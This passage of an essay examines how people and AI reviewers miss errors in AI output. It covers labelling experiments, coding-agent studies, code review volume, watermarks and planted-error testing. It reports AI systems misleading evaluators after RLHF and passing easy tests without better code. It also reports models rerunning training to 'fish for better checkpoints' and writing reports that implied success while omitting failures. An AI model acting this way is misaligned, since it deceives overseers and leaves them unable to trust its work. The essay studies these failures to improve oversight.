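The 80% might fall too, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this in a field experiment with image labellers, who also raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced errors, but when only 10% of the images were targets, the pooled judgments missed even more of them than individuals did. In the example, odd-looking faults go from one output in 167 to one in 2,000. If reviewers then noticed 40% of them instead of 80%, they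 would catch two faults out of 50.

### Training with a judge who can't check

In the best-known test of this argument, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from people's ratings or from software imitating them. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the story, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

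The training barely changed the model's accuracy, but the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

In a separate experiment, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program a model had written. In a pilot study, such evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After this training, the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. As in the worked example, the remaining faults were harder to see. The model made fewer of the common errors that people check for, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

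Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems with the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). While repeating the story task, they noticed that the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, which made them suspicious enough to check the code. The code cut the stories so short that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable, and the software that scored the answers did not receive the story. After they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and made a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

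The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the part with human evaluators, so the measurements still show that these particular models misled people more often after training. They are poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect, but they do show what can happen when a model learns from a judge who can't check the answer. A rater with three minutes to judge a long story is close to that position. The programming result is harder to interpret because the experiment's code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code that the students found hard to read.

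### People checking AI work

More recent experiments leave training aside and measure how many errors people catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent for six small tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. The participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

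Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, and across the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If it is real, visible failures have helped keep reviewers alert, and reviewers would be less alert with a model that rarely fails visibly.

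Programming skill seemed to help, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. By contrast, frequent users of language models in Russell and colleagues' experiment were extremely good at recognising machine-written articles. Familiarity with the models seems to help people recognise a machine's style much more than it helps them find its mistakes.

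Showing people more of the process doesn't necessarily help either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, so people need to supervise it while it runs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested displays meant to make this possible, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company could read each step and look at screenshots. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

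Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. The extra confidence is a bad sign, although 12 people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

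Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Even when they recognised an error, they rarely changed their own rating.

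Wrong advice can also make people less accurate than they would be alone. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, each shown with an AI suggestion. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% and 19.8% of the time, respectively. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the AI model had low confidence, people adopted 77% of its correct suggestions and 61% of its incorrect ones, so their agreement was weak evidence of whether the model was right.

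These experiments probably don't give a fair estimate of miss rates at work. People have more at stake in their own jobs and know the material better. But the experiments contain far more errors than most real work does (the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the radiologists' 40 cases), and rarer errors are usually harder to catch.

### Review when AI writes most of the code

At work, people may also have less time for each item. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes per engineer with AI. The company had almost reached it by April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many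 to deal with. This is how review changed over the period:

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People went on approving about half of all changes without a comment.

Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, so a low rate of undone changes could mean that there were few faults or that few were noticed. He and colleagues add that these measures miss outages and problems that build up slowly. They see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out some harm.

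The problem at this company was the volume of code, not reviewers giving code less scrutiny because a machine had written it. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source AI projects. Changes with signs of AI use got human review less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted each contributor suitably. The review rate was much lower for the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators. It fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

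A reviewer short of time may read only the summary, which can be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

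Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

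These reports described their methods in detail but left out that the methods barely worked or weren't new, so a reader might not have noticed anything odd. Epoch's researchers discovered this by checking each result and reading the records of what the models had done.

### Reasons to worry less

Most of the tells with a clear end date are habits of style or blunders that any adult would catch, so supervisors lose very little when these tells disappear. The em dash, for example, never indicated that a sum was wrong or a program unsafe. The Python experiment also supports this, since knowing AI agents well didn't help people find defects. It would be a mistake to keep models writing oddly so that supervisors stay suspicious, because suspecting everything a machine writes doesn't help them find the faulty 1%.

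Better models also make fewer errors, and in the worked example that outweighed the loss of visible signs. This reply is strong for routine tasks but weaker where people give better models harder work, since the number of faults may then stay the same. The best models still fall short on some ordinary jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

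People are still good at spotting new oddities. They were the first to notice OpenAI's goblins, and a strange preference for one letter exposed the faulty code behind Wen and colleagues' story experiment. No existing test checked for either. But both patterns recurred, so people had many chances to see them, whereas a wrong total in one spreadsheet appears once, to one reviewer. Noticing anomalies is therefore likely to remain useful for discovering new kinds of problem, but it is much less reliable for catching each fault.

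### Disclosure and watermarks

Article 50 of the AI Act means people no longer have to work out for themselves whether they are dealing with a machine. Unlike Article 14, it already applies. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and mark generated content so that machines can detect it (EM Law, 2026). Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

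These disclosure duties work only where operators comply, and they don't cover everything. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary compliance guide, has separate provisions for text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. Much machine-written text may therefore carry no visible label. Disclosure also doesn't show whether the content is correct.

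A text watermark usually works by making a model slightly favour certain tokens according to a secret key, so that software with the key can detect the mark by counting them. Suppose the key picks out half of all tokens, and the watermark raises their share from 50% to 60%. A 25-token chat message would then contain 15 of them on average instead of 12.5, but an unmarked message has 15 or more about one time in five. In 1,000 tokens the average would be 600 instead of 500, and an unmarked text would practically never reach 600 by chance.

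A watermark doesn't depend on a model's writing style, unlike detectors that learn that style and can fail when a new generation comes out. But watermarks are much less dependable in text than the example suggests, partly because a model often has only one sensible next word and can't favour another. The law firm PLMJ notes that the European code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable methods and gives only specialists access to it.

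### Planted errors

An organisation can find out how well its reviewers work by planting errors and counting how many they catch. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a measure from signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how well someone separates a signal from noise:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct items wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A reviewer who flags everything catches every error but gets no credit, because the false alarms cancel the gain. The experts in the *EduPanel* study caught 44% of errors with 10% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. To catch 90% with the same rate of false alarms, they would need a d′ of about 2.6. Telling them to be more suspicious would raise both the share caught and the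 share of false alarms, so they would need more time, more knowledge or better evidence to reach that level.

The paper also recommends measuring what reviewers can do without their automated checker, in case it fails. Planted errors may also help if they make faults less rare, though the image-labelling experiment suggests that false alarms would rise too. Feedback might help as well. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that improvement, and participants remained just as confident when they were wrong.

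The main weakness of testing reviewers with planted mistakes is that somebody has to think of the mistakes. Reviewers may do well on these and still miss the kinds that a new model makes.

### Independent checks of results

For some work, a supervisor can check the result without judging how it looks. Rerunning Fable 5's method a few times and counting every run would, on average, show no gain. Software can compare an agent's hours, number of reviews and page count with its instructions, which would have caught all the breaches that Normal Tech describes. These checks work equally well on polished and clumsy output.

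Checks can take a lot of work, however. Owen and Bye point out that using AI for research is less valuable if someone has to check all of it carefully. Checks also cover only what somebody wrote into them. The silent defects in the Python experiment passed every automatic check, and Wen and colleagues' model learned to pass two easy tests without learning to write better programs. A test that developers also use as a reward may therefore become less informative over time. For a legal opinion or a business plan, there may be no result to check until much later.

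### Automated review

AI systems can read everything, and they don't get bored. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so using several catches many more errors. But combining systems also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count. It is also unknown how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

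Automated review doesn't necessarily relieve human reviewers. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), programmers who used AI to review code didn't report less trouble with the volume of reviews. Interviews suggested that people with too much to review were more likely to turn to AI, which could hide a benefit from using it.

A more basic limit is that the checker may share the weaknesses of the model it checks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that when models had failed to improve a flawed answer on their own, they were also worse at judging answers to that question. Different models' errors may not be independent either. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found highly correlated errors among larger, more accurate models, even from different companies,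 and Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same errors.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had already found that both people and models had more trouble spotting missing premises than contradictions or inventions. Detection also depended on the instructions. Models detected 31% of the omissions when given a general request to find errors and 79% when given a list of error types to look for, and in both cases they wrongly flagged 20% of the sound arguments. When the instructions focused on omissions, detection rose to 90%, but the models then flagged half of the sound arguments.
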